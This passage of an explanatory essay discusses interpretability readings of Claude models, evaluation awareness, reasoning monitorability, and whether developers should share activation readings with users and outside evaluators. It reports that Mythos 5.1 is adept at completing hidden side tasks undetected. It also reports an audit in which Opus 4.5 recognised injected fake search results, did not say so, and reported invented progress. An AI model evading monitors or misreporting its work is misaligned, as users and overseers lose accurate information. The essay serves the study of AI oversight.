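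Anthropic published the most recent of these cards, the *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on September 1, 2026. Its analyses of model internals are in a section on how far readers can rely on the rest of the assessment. According to the card, Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

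These examples all come from one developer examining its own models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness and that monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write. It also objects that most of the evaluators come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The auditing contest has a similar weakness, since Claude models served as the target, the auditor and the judge. The critique argues that the methods don't justify so much confidence in some of the card's conclusions, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

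### What outsiders can read

Anyone who wants to decode a model's activations needs its weights, or activations that the developer has recorded and shared. Ordinary chat apps and APIs return text, not activations, so someone using Claude through them can't apply a lens to it. Running a Claude transcript through an open model produces the open model's activations, not Claude's. Outsiders can still study open models, and Anthropic has published its J-lens code for them to use.

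Developers differ in how much written reasoning they show users. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought and hid the full text. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, displayed the full text. Even a full display leaves out anything the model represents but doesn't write, including most of the suspicions that the NLA study measured.

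External evaluators get more access to models than the public does. Anthropic says it gave them versions of Mythos 5.1 with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and used their findings in its decision to launch. A version without that training lets a tester find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The tester would also need the model's activations, or a developer willing to run the analysis, to find out what the model represents while it does those things.

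Independent checks became more important in the second half of 2026. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

### Reasons to keep readings with researchers

Confabulation would cause more trouble for users than for researchers, who can compare many positions, erase a direction or build an attribution graph before they trust a reading. A user could check a reading's text against the conversation, but couldn't test a claim about the model's motives. False alarms would also add up. If an app read every token of a 500-token reply with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token, and the errors were independent, about 39% of harmless replies would contain at least one false alarm.

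Sharing readings also carries privacy risks. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the conversation word for word, and they can include a user's gender or occupation when the model has inferred them from context. Giving an outside evaluator readings from real conversations could therefore reveal things the users never stated. Readings could also show users parts of a system prompt that a business building on the model may want to keep confidential. But users who see readings of their own messages learn nothing private about anyone else, and most test transcripts contain no user data.

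A reading could also stop being informative once developers train models to make it look good. OpenAI gave a similar reason for hiding o1's chain of thought. It wanted to use the text for monitoring, so it decided not to train the model to make the text comply with its policies or please users, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage.

Experiments with the J-lens show that both training and prompting can change readings. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on those reflections. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in its readings even when nobody had asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved, and erasing the directions for those words largely undid the improvement, so in this case the new readings corresponded to a real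 change in the model.

In another, less reassuring experiment, they showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens reading. But a probe for Python, with the J-lens directions removed, barely moved, although it responded strongly to real Python code. So a word can appear in a model's readings without a matching change in how the model represents the thing itself. If developers rewarded a model for readings that look honest, the word "honest" might appear in them without the model becoming much more honest.

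This is mainly an argument against training on readings, whoever sees them. Hiding readings from users doesn't help if the developer trains on them. Showing readings to users creates this pressure only if users' reactions influence later training, or if the developer starts to worry about how the readings look.

### Reasons to share them more widely

Researchers outside Anthropic have had to test its claims on other models, so a failed replication, like those of the J-lens on Qwen, may reflect only a difference between models. With access to Claude's activations, they could repeat the original test. Evaluators with the same access could also recalculate the awareness rates with a stricter rule than one flag in 50, use a judge from another developer, and look at cases Anthropic chose not to publish.

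Developers could let outside evaluators read a model's activations without releasing its weights. They could run the analyses that evaluators request, or let evaluators decode activations on the developer's own computers. Using only test transcripts, rather than real conversations, would avoid most of the privacy problem.

Users have a more direct interest, because readings sometimes reveal that an answer is misleading. In one audit, Opus 4.5 looked up recent interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The J-lens gave "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model had recognised the trick. But the model didn't mention this in its reply, and reported progress that it had made up. A real user would have wanted to know that the search results looked false and that the model had invented its answer. A plain warning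 would be more useful to that user than a list of 25 tokens. Researchers could use such readings to train models to give these warnings, or to test whether they do, but this could make the readings less reliable.

The case for telling users is stronger if a developer acts on a reading, for instance by blocking a request or suspending an account because a decoder detected harmful intent. The user couldn't see the evidence, and the transcript might contain nothing to support it. With the accuracy in the 94,000-position example, nearly all the flags would be false if harmful intent were as rare as the target in that example. The people affected would need to know that a reading contributed to the decision, and someone other than the developer would need to be able to check that reading.
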